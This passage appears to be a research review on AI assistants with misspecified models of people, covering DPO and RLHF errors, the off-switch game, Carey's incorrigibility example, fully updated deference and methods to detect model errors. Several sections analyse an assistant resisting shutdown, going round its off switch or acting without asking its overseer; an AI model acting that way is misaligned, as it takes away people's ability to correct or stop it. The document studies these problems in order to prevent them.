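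The two models agree when people compare single answers to a single prompt, because both answers start from that prompt and no later turns follow. They can disagree when the answer is one turn of a long conversation or one stage of a longer job. An answer that pleases the user now but leads her to a worse outcome later has high immediate reward but also high regret.

### When the language model cannot fit the comparisons

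Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular and cheaper alternative to RLHF that does without a separate reward model. It takes the score of an answer to be

λ × log (probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

and adjusts the language model until these scores fit the comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO and RLHF both reach the best policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the best policy.

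A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it cannot set every probability independently. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO then finds the closest fit it can, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. This is again a best-fit parameter, but here the error comes from the limits of the language model, while the evaluators behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model says.

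In one example, three answers are worth 2, 3 and 1. The language model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. If λ = 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ to about 0.5 because people prefer the first. This rightly makes the first answer more likely than the third, but it also cuts the probability of the second answer, the best one, from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls to 1.88.

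If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have lowered θ to about −0.25, and the average reward would have risen to 2.09. Both datasets record people's preferences correctly. With an accurate reward model, RLHF could not have lowered the average reward, because it could always have left the language model unchanged.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the score of each answer in the training data, and restricts these numbers so that they should not change which policy is best. They tested it on three small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The largest, Llama 3.1 8B, gave these results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

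| Training data | Accuracy before training | After DPO | After AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference data | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Questions from the same benchmark | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

With the general data, DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects. In history, for instance, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. These effects are large, but AuxDPO's extra numbers may help for reasons other than the one in the theory. The models are also far smaller than the leading chatbots, which have much more capacity to fit their data. The results also don't measure how much harm a wrong model of people does, because the right answers on this test are the same for everyone.

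### What larger models and more data can fix

Whether more comparisons and bigger models will make these errors negligible depends on where the errors come from.

| Cause of the error | More comparisons of the same kind | Larger models | Other evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model cannot fit the comparisons | No | Yes | Comparisons between the best answers |
| People disagree, and their prompts contain clues | No | Partly | Who is asking, and how much it matters to them |
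| People disagree, and their prompts contain no clues | No | No | The same |
| Evaluators see only part of the work | No | No, and possibly worse | Complete records of the work |
| Evaluators compare regret | Often, in familiar surroundings | Not tested | Comparisons in varied surroundings |

Increasing a reward model's capacity does not by itself solve the problem of hidden context, because the Borda count theorem holds even when the reward model can be any function. Even the largest reward model would fit a 60–40 split in favor of A by scoring A 0.41 points above B. Lang and colleagues likewise assume that the reward model fits the comparisons perfectly. In their easy case, a less capable assistant that did not know how to suppress error messages would have earned 3.5 instead of 3.0.

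*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim for capacity. It argues that if a share γ of the comparisons are coin tosses, DPO has an error proportional to γ, while RLHF with a rich enough reward model has an error proportional to γ², which is much smaller when γ is small. This assumes that the reward model can represent a nearly correct reward, but training may not select that reward. With γ = 0.1, an answer that should win 90% of comparisons wins 86%. A Bradley-Terry model with unlimited capacity fits the 86% exactly and learns a score difference of 1.82 instead of 2.20. The better answer still scores higher, but the extra capacity has not removed the error in scale.

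Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report numerical utilities instead of choices, ordinary least-squares regression converges on the average utility even with hidden context, which collecting more comparisons cannot achieve. Developers would then have to make a new assumption about people, that one person's 10 means the same as another's, and this may also be wrong.

Larger models have one advantage in that they can use clues about the user. A student who asks how to pay for college without help from her parents reveals much about her situation. In the 60–40 example, suppose a reward model can tell from the prompt which group a user belongs to and is right 80% of the time. Of the users it places in the minority, 73% prefer B, so all of them get B. Of the rest, 86% prefer A, so all of them get A. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 3.68. With perfect identification, it would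 be 4.6. But 3.68 is still less than the 4 that the language model would get by giving everyone B, because the reward model still does not account for how much B matters to the people it places in the wrong group.

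## Whether uncertainty keeps a misspecified assistant open to correction

A person whose assistant keeps making the same mistake can still stop the assistant if it lets her. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Some researchers hoped that in assistance games, R's uncertainty about what H wants would make R corrigible without anyone programming it to obey.

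### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined this hope in a game with a single decision. R has an action in mind whose value to H is U. H knows U, but R does not. R can do one of three things:

- act at once, without giving H a chance to stop it;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- tell H what it intends and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch R off.

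A rational H allows the action if U is positive and switches R off if it is negative. Waiting therefore gives her U or 0, whichever is larger. That amount is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than what R expects from acting or from switching itself off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better if R thinks U could be positive and could be negative.

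*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that may book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, she agrees only when the booking has positive value to her. There is a 60% chance of that, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant should still ask, but the gain from asking falls from 8 to 0.5.

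In this argument, H's decision is evidence about U. If R thought she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of E[U], so R could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off.

H's mistakes also weaken R's reason to wait. An R that is certain of U should wait only if H never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For an R whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

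gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that H allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she reverses what R would have done alone. Suppose R expects the action to be worth 3, and H misjudges its worth by a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Waiting is then worth 0.02 more than acting if R's uncertainty about the action's worth has a standard deviation of 2, but 0.02 less if it has a standard deviation of 1.

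An overconfident R may act when it should wait. Exaggerating R's doubts might prevent this, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that R is most useful when its stated uncertainty matches its real uncertainty. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

### When R's model says that no objection can be right

Suppose R thinks that its action is worth either 2 or 4 to H, with equal probability, and that she wrongly stops it 10% of the time. R expects a value of 3 from acting and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from waiting, so it acts. In fact the action is worth −5, and H would probably have stopped it.

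R is uncertain here only about how good the action is. In its model the action is never bad, so R would see any decision by H to stop it as a mistake.

Repeated objections don't help. If R thinks H objects by mistake 10% of the time whether the action is worth 2 or 4, an objection is equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't change R's belief about the action's value. Neither would ten objections in a row, which have a probability of one in ten billion under R's model.

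R becomes harder to stop if it can learn how careless H is. Suppose it starts by estimating that she makes mistakes 10% of the time, and holds that estimate about as firmly as if it had seen her make one mistake in ten decisions. After ten straight objections, its estimate rises to 55%, and it values waiting at only 1.35. If R instead assumes that H is noisily rational, her objections lower its estimate of U, though never below 2, because she would be more likely to object to an action worth 2 than to one worth 4.

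A wrong behavioural model can do the same damage even when Θ contains the truth. Suppose R gives −5 a probability of 20% and divides the rest equally between 2 and 4, but believes H's objections are unrelated to U. R values acting at 1.4 and waiting at 1.26, so it acts. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the general case, in which an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in human intervention has a reason to treat that intervention as a drawback.

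### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can remove R's reason to obey a shutdown order. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, H's reward parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. R can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With 10% probability, a programmer has made a sign error that causes R to value the risky route at 2 + 52θ.

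An R with the sign error always takes the risky route, because it calculates that the route is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. H's orders can change R's belief about θ but not the formula that uses it. In 5% of games the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so H loses 50. These games alone lower her average by 2.5. The best average she can achieve is about −1.05, compared with about 1.5 without the error.

Adding an off switch partway along the risky route doesn't change this. Switching off is worth 0, and the faulty R thinks that continuing is worth at least 2, so it ignores the order. Carey then tries several repairs:

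| Repair | What the faulty R does | H's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code R to obey shutdown orders | Shuts down when told to | 0.9 |
| The same, but R can go round the switch | Goes round it, in case H presses it | Below 0 |
| Also give R a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does an R without the fault | 0 |
| Pay R for shutting down whatever it expected from continuing | Obeys if going round costs it a little, but goes round if that gains it a little | 0.9 or below 0 |

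Carey chose these numbers to make the point, so they aren't evidence of how often such faults occur or how much harm they do. His argument depends on an error in a part of R's model that R does not question. If Θ had included both signs, an order to shut down would have been strong evidence that the risky route was harmful. The earlier theorems assume that R draws correct conclusions about θ from H's behaviour, so they don't protect her here. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar trouble.

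### Refusals that need no error

Even an R with the right model doesn't always wait. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, asking gains only 0.5, so R should book without asking if an interruption would lower the user's utility by more than that. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the off-switch game depend on H losing no utility by giving feedback.

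Neth points out that R may also mishear. If R mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, with probability q, asking is worth 40.5 − 41q, so booking at once is better when q is above about 1.2%. An R that knows q is above this level books at once, which is the right choice on average, though the hotel is still unwanted 10% of the time.

Neth also argues that R may not value learning. I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation if she maximises expected utility and is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real R could not be certain of doing it.

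These worries matter little in the original game. If H is rational, then whatever the value of U, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, so even a very cautious R has no reason not to wait. H's switch also determines the outcome regardless of how R updates. The worries are more serious if R only hears H's answer and then decides for itself.

R may also have a reason not to wait if it knows something that H doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, R writes code to delete some of H's files. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only R can see which. H's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only H knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

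| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If R always asks, H should say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. R can raise the average to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. H can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she knows when to refuse. R therefore bypasses H half the time, even though H is perfectly rational, R's model is correct, and both want the same thing.

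Garber and colleagues also found that giving H more information can make R defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, R asks about both kinds of code if H knows only the first digit of the version number. If she knows the full number, R asks about only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. If R knows nothing useful that H doesn't, always deferring to H is one of the best strategies.

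R's refusal does not make H worse off on average in any of these cases. The refusal becomes harmful if R's model is also wrong. Suppose running legacy code on version 2.0 also deletes H's photographs, so its true value is −20, but R's model has no feature for photographs. R still runs legacy code without asking, and the average payoff is −3.

*Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, gives four conditions that together ensure that an assistance-game R never stays on when a vigilant H would have asked it to shut down:

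- R can work out what H values from its observations.
- R really controls whether it shuts down.
- H never asks for a shutdown when continuing would be better.
- R knows everything H has observed, apart from her values.

A misspecified R fails the first condition. The R in the file example fails the fourth even if its model is right, because it doesn't know which version H has.

### Fully updated deference

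In the off-switch game, H's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if R had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a broader objection, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Suppose R thinks H has one of three possible reward functions. It starts pursuing the first, sees her reach for the off switch, and concludes that the true one must be the second or the third, which it considers equally likely. Pursuing the right one is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so pursuing either has an expected value of 5. Suppose also that no compromise does better. If people could achieve 6 on their own, R should let H switch it off.

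But if R can avoid shutdown, find out which reward function is right, and then pursue that one, it can expect a reward of nearly 10. R's uncertainty gave it a reason to defer only because it had no better way to resolve that uncertainty. If R expects to learn more later, it also has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Making R believe that it can't learn any more doesn't keep it open to correction. R defers because it thinks people's actions reflect the true reward function, but if they do, R can learn by watching them. If R has doubts that no observation could resolve, it acts on the average of the remaining possible reward functions, as though that average were a fixed objective.

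The argument has four premises:

1. R can learn about H's reward without letting her switch it off.
2. Once it has learned, R can achieve much more than people would without it.
3. Resisting shutdown costs less than R expects to gain.
4. The reward function R ends up with is far from the true one.

The first three are enough to make R resist, even if its model is right. The fourth makes its resistance a disaster for H. The second is less secure than the example suggests, because people who switch R off can then build a better assistant. If that raised the value of shutdown from 6 to 9, R would gain much less by resisting.

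### Whether a broad prior is enough

Russell and Yudkowsky discussed the objection in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that R should start from a weak, broad prior and converge gradually, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. R could be certain of something false only if its prior had ruled out the truth, and he says a prior should never do that. He also argued that staying on to observe is itself an action, so R has a reason to ask about that too unless it is sure that staying on is harmless.

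Giving the true value even a small probability makes a large difference. In a variant of the earlier example, R gives the action's true value, −5, a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between 2 and 4. R models H as giving the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, with independent mistakes.

| Objections R has heard | Probability R gives to −5 | Acting looks worth | Waiting looks worth |
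|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.92 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 8% | 2.33 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 45% | −0.60 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88% | −4.04 | −0.12 |

R prefers waiting after one objection and would switch itself off after three, but without any objection it would have acted at the start. To wait unprompted, it would need to give −5 a probability of more than 6.25%, or about 0.7% if the possible harm were −50. A broad prior works best if it includes the worst outcomes and R reads objections correctly. If R thinks all of H's objections come from one misunderstanding, the second and third give it very little new evidence.

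Yudkowsky answered that R stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to write would by then have settled on something far from human values. Carey objects on more practical grounds that, to be uncertain about everything that could matter, R would have to reason over all possible worlds and reward functions. That is intractable, so programmers would have to approximate it without making a serious mistake.

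Russell also argued that the prior need not contain the exact truth. He reasoned that if R maximised a reward function only 0.1% different from the true one, H would still get at least 99.9% of the possible utility, probably far more than she could achieve alone. Whether this is right depends on what "0.1% different" means. If R never misjudges an outcome by more than 0.1% of the range from worst to best, its choice falls short of the best one by at most 0.2% of that range. But a good fit to H's past behaviour doesn't show that R's errors are that small for outcomes she has never faced.

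Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree about whether R could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The hidden-feature example shows that this can happen in a simple setting, but not that it would happen to an advanced AI with a very broad prior. Neither side offers experimental evidence.

Russell's side can also rightly say that a well-specified R should stop deferring as it learns. The toddler's car should ignore the toddler, and H benefits when R correctly overrides her mistakes. But R's confidence that H is making a mistake doesn't show that R is well specified, because an R whose model is missing a feature can be just as confident.

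### Obedience that doesn't depend on the inferred reward

For these reasons, some researchers want R to obey a shutdown order whatever it believes about H's preferences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two approaches. One changes R's reward so that R is indifferent between continuing and shutting down. The other designs R to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it, so that it has no reason to prevent an interruption. Some ordinary learning algorithms already behave this way.

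Neither is a complete solution. Carey's repairs show that indifference can fail if R gains even slightly by avoiding the switch. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) seeks a solution by changing the structure of R's preferences as well as making R uncertain. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another, so a designer could in principle put obedience above every reward R might infer.

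Carey favours a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify. The module should be able to override R, and R should have a slight incentive to keep it and no incentive to disable it, even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. This seems more realistic than getting the whole model of H right, but Carey only describes what the module should do and does not build one.

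If R obeys unconditionally, it will also stop when H is wrong to stop it. That is often acceptable, since switching off an assistant that books hotels does little harm, but switching off a car on a motorway can be dangerous. A reliable switch also helps only if H knows when to use it. In the file example, she may have no reason to press it until her photographs are gone.

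## Detecting a wrong model and limiting the damage

H would not have to watch for harm so closely if R could detect when its model of her doesn't fit and then act more cautiously. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, along with ways to improve the model or rely on it less.

### The burn-in test

Milli and colleagues built a test for missing features in the order-following game. A maximum likelihood R that has seen only one order obeys it if and only if some θ in Θ ranks the ordered action first. An R with enough features should therefore be one that would obey nearly every order if it had seen only that order.

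The test has four steps:

1. For the first ten rounds, R does whatever H orders.
2. R takes each of the ten orders separately, finds the θ that makes that order most probable, and checks whether this θ ranks the ordered action first.
3. R works out what share of the ten orders passed.
4. If the share is below a threshold slightly under 1, R obeys H from then on. Otherwise, it starts acting on an estimate of θ based on all her orders.

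In simulations, R earned more reward with the test than without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

The test works well if R sees one feature of each of ten actions. Only orders for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can pass, so if H's orders depend little on the feature, about two in ten will pass. The chance that nine or more of the ten orders pass is then about 4 in a million. R therefore stays obedient, which is right because following H's orders earns about 70% of the best possible reward, while acting on one feature out of ten earns only 26%.

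The test weakens quickly as R gains features. If someone orders one of ten randomly drawn actions at random, the order passes 20% of the time with one visible feature, about 54% with two, about 82% with three, and always with nine. With three features and a threshold of nine in ten, R would pass the test about 44% of the time and start overriding H, even though it would eventually earn only 52% of the best possible reward.

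If H chooses between only two actions, the test has no power, because some θ always favours the action she ordered unless the two look identical to R. In the hidden-feature example, R passes the test every time, starts acting on its own estimate, and overrides a quarter of H's orders, even though those orders are correct.

A stricter test could check whether a single θ explains all the orders. H would fail it in that example, but so would the careless person whose mistakes R ought to correct. Their orders follow the same pattern, so no test that uses only D1 and the orders can tell them apart.

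R could test whether H cares about the hidden feature or is just careless by offering her the same two options again on another day. If she cares about the feature and never errs, she makes the same choice both times. If she is careless and her errors are independent, she repeats her choice only two-thirds of the time on average, so if R repeats ten different choices, the chance that all ten match is about 1.7%. Ten matches would therefore be strong evidence against random errors, but not against a habit, since someone who always clicks the top search result would also repeat herself if the results stayed in the same order.

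### Mixing in obedience

Milli and colleagues also suggest having R obey with probability c in each round and otherwise act on its own estimate. If c falls to zero over time, an R with the right model still reaches the maximum autonomy advantage. A burn-in period is the special case in which c is 1 for a fixed number of rounds and 0 afterwards.

If the model is wrong, letting c fall to zero only postpones the persistent error. Keeping c fixed limits the error but gives up some of the benefit of correcting a careless person. In the hidden-feature example, the person who never errs loses 0.165 a round when R overrides her, and the careless person loses 0.117 when R obeys her, each compared with the better policy for her. If R instead obeys a random 59% of orders, each loses about 0.068.

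An R that can represent both possible people can do better on average by comparing the two losses. Obeying is the better policy if R assigns more than a 41% probability to missing the feature. But the orders can't change that probability, so it stays where the designer set it unless R gets a different kind of evidence, such as a repeated choice or an answer to a question.

### Corrections that make sense under no hypothesis

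A robot that learns from physical corrections has the same problem. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people. Because the push also brought the arm closer to the table, the robot wrongly learns that she wants it to stay low.

Bobu and colleagues treat β, the reliability of the person's choices, as something to infer along with θ:

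P(θ, β | input) ∝ P(input | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

If some θ makes the input look sensible, the robot infers a high β and learns from the input. If the input looks irrational under every θ, it infers a low β. With β near zero, every input is about equally likely whatever θ is, so the robot's belief about θ hardly changes. This requires fixing the length of θ, because the predictions depend only on the product βθ.

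Doing this calculation in full is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. The researchers therefore compare the push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

estimated β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight she gives to saving effort. Suppose k = 2, λ = 1, and the robot's model includes only the distance to the table. If she pushes 3 units down and 1 sideways, the smallest equivalent push is 3 units down, and the estimate is 2 / [2 × (10 − 9)] = 1. If she pushes 1 unit down and 3 sideways, the estimate is 2 / [2 × (10 − 1)] ≈ 0.11. The robot treats a low estimate as evidence that she meant to change something else, so it learns less from the push.

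To turn this estimate into a probability, the researchers first recorded corrections from 12 people who had been told what to correct. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature.

They then ran a user study in which 12 people corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. In two of the four tasks the arm moved too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In just one task of each pair, the robot's model included the feature the person was trying to correct. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, then did every task with both the new method and a standard one that learned fully from every push.

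When the robot lacked the feature, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour with the new method than with the standard one (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't feel that the robot completed the task better or understood them better. (The paper gives p = 0.0046 for unintended learning, but the F statistic and degrees of freedom printed beside it imply about 0.02.)

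*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same user study and extends the method to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. When they tried to keep the arm away from a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right θ with high confidence. When they tried to keep the arm away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every θ.

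But when the person started in a different position, some of the demonstrations that avoided her body also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot became confident that people cared about the laptop. The method can also lower the robot's confidence when nothing is missing. When asked to keep the arm near the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's feature implied that they should lower it immediately. Individual demonstrations therefore looked noisy, although all 12 together led to the right answer.

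### Noise or a missing feature

R can't determine from a low estimate of β alone whether to obey H. If her order was a slip, R should correct it, but if she was responding to something R can't see, R should do as she says. In the hidden-feature example, R reaches the same estimate for a person who makes slips as for one who responds to the feature R can't see.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask in some settings, and in others ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it keeps the robot from learning something false. But in the order-following game, a robot R that ignored an order and acted on its earlier beliefs would override the human H in exactly the cases where the burn-in test would make it obey her.

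Their method also can't tell a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model. The biggest limitation, in their view, is that a large hypothesis space can often explain an input fairly well even when it leaves out the truth, so R mistakes the misfit for slight noise. They expect more varied input to help, because a single wrong θ is less likely to explain all of it. But new random pairs of actions would not help in the hidden-feature example, because the noise model already fits H's orders at every value of D1.

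### Improving the model

The main remedies differ in what they change, and none of them removes every kind of error.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| More features, or learned ones | Simulations | Concerns that nobody includes or teaches |
| Targeted questions | Simulations and a study of 12 people | Concerns outside the list of features |
| Human models learned from data | Tests with real Minecraft players | Users unlike the people in the data |
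| Biases inferred during use | Simulated users | Biases outside the assumed set |
| Cautious choices with inverse reward design | Simulated grid worlds | Needless caution, and dangers R can't distinguish |
| Revising the objective over time | Theory | Harm that H notices too late |
| Mixing in obedience | Simulations | H's own mistakes |

Adding features is the most direct remedy if someone knows what to add. A language model can suggest candidates from a description of the task. A robot can also learn a new feature from the person. Andreea Bobu and colleagues later had people guide a robot from situations where the missing feature was strong to ones where it was weak, so that the robot could learn a function whose value decreases along the path. This works only if the person knows what the robot is missing and the robot's raw observations contain it.

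If R has the right features but is unsure of their weights, it can ask the person about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes a robot that begins with a few demonstrations. An earlier method sorts the robot's features into ones the person taught well, ones she taught poorly, and ones that don't matter for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes the weights of the third are close to zero. It then asks her to choose between two movements at a time, picking the pairs it expects to learn most from.

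In simulations, the robot's reward was 13.0% higher after five questions than with a standard method of choosing questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. Much of the gain seems to have come from discarding the misleading evidence, since a version that only set the irrelevant weights close to zero improved less.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In a study of 12 people who answered ten questions per task, both the new starting belief and these explanations significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. But the researchers gave the robot a correct list of poorly taught features in every condition, so the study didn't test what happens when that list is wrong.

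The explanations also add the assumption that H ignores every other feature when R asks her to. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself. Even if H follows the instruction exactly, her answers don't show how much the named feature matters compared with the rest. In the simulations, adding explanations to the standard method eventually led to worse results than using the standard method alone.

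Another option is to learn the behavioural model, either from recordings before deployment, as with the Minecraft assistant, or from the user as R helps her. De Peuter and Kaski (2023) take the second approach in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant infers a user's reward and biases together, but only suggests actions to her.

In one task, AI assistants helped simulated users plan a day trip from 100 possible stops. About half of the users had a bias that made them refuse any stop more than 500 metres from their current route. After the first 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether a user had this bias did better than both one that assumed everyone had it and one that assumed nobody did.

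In a second task, the simulated users managed the stock of three products and were too optimistic or pessimistic about demand to varying degrees. The average rewards were:

| Type of help | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Infer the reward, then take over | 165.6 |
| Give advice | 185.5 |
| Take over, knowing the true reward | 187.6 |

De Peuter and Kaski suggest that advice does well partly because users can reject bad suggestions. In their model, the user first picks an action and then decides whether to switch to the suggested one. If the suggestion is worth 2 points less than her own choice and β = 1 for this decision, she accepts it 12% of the time.

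The simulated users fit the assistant's general model of behaviour, so it had to infer only their particular biases and goals. The researchers didn't test an assistant with the wrong kind of behavioural model. Advice protects H only as far as she can recognise a bad suggestion, and even good advice can do harm if she follows only part of it. R also needs some assumptions to separate her biases from her values, as the argument about planners and rewards showed.

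### Being careful with a wrong objective

R can also plan on the assumption that its objective is incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who builds a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass. She tests it only on grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't assign a sensible value to lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through.

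In their method, the robot treats the reward function she wrote as evidence about the one she had in mind. It assumes that she was more likely to write a function if that function leads to good behaviour in the environment where she tested it:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment. That environment has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect V, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. Calculating the robot's belief exactly is too hard in practice. As an approximation, the robot can act as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the test environment, and then apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

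Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid the lava. Suppose a shortcut crosses two squares of lava and saves 4 points. Both squares have the same value, and the robot thinks −10, 0 and 10 are equally likely. The lava's expected value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. A robot that plans for the worst case goes the long way round, because the shortcut could lose it 16 points. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious, including maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of a whole path, and comparing each state with a reference point.

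Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that inverse reward design with cautious planning did much better in simulated grid worlds than following the written reward literally. In some tests the designer had not built a feature for lava, so the robot had to notice from its raw observations that something was different. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards can differ from the set of rewards the designer could have written, so the robot can consider concerns she left out.

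The method assumes that the robot knows where the designer tested her reward function, and that the function worked well there. A travel assistant tested only on direct flights could use the method to stay cautious about layovers, as long as its description of a trip includes the number of flights. But an assistant that assumes the worst about everything new will never book a hotel that H hasn't tried, however good the hotel looks.

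The person can also keep updating the objective after deployment, an arrangement Hadfield-Menell calls a "dynamic incentive protocol". In the recommender example, suppose the system first raises revenue and engagement at the expense of diversity and well-being. If the person switches the objective to diversity and well-being when revenue and engagement reach 6, and switches back when diversity and well-being reach 6, her utility reaches the range of 19.5 to 20 and stays there. If she instead waits each time until the system has finished optimising, her utility repeatedly falls to 14.1.

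This can work even though each objective leaves out half of what she values, but only if she notices when something she values is declining, the harm is reversible, and she can change the system's objective. Being able to revise the objective is of little benefit to someone who can't see the decline until the system has finished.

### Helping without inferring rewards

An assistant might avoid these errors by not inferring a reward function at all. *AvE* (2020), short for "Assistance via Empowerment", notes that inferring goals can fail when the human model is misspecified, and proposes that the assistant increase the person's control over her surroundings instead. Researchers call this control empowerment, and measure it by how much information her actions carry about what happens next:

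empowerment = average of log₂ [P(future state | her action) / P(future state)]

Suppose H is equally likely to take either of two doors, which lead to different rooms. Her empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a box blocks one door, she ends up in the same room whatever she tries, and her empowerment is 0. R can therefore help by moving the box, without knowing which room she prefers.

The 2020 method estimated empowerment by simulating random actions by the person and measuring how widely the final states varied, which is difficult in complicated environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) estimates it with a neural network that learns which future states tend to follow each action. The newer method also uses the person's actual behaviour, so R gains nothing by giving her control she never uses. The paper reports that this method outperforms earlier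 ones in grid worlds with obstacles and also works in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

They prove that empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward, assuming that she is Boltzmann-rational, every state is reachable, R looks far enough ahead, and her possible reward functions are spread evenly over all states. The guarantee therefore needs a model of her reward, even though the algorithm doesn't. It also covers only the average over many possible people or goals, so a particular person may not benefit.

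The new assumption is that more influence over the future is better for H. That would help the woman who is afraid of take-offs, because an assistant that leaves the choice of flight to her doesn't need to know about her fear. But empowerment counts how many different outcomes she can bring about, not how much she cares about them. Suppose R can let her choose her hotel room or her flight, but not both. Eight rooms that differ only in colour give her up to 3 bits of control, while a choice between a direct flight and a layover gives her at most 1, so R would let her choose the room. R also wouldn't override a careless person's mistakes, even when doing so would benefit her.

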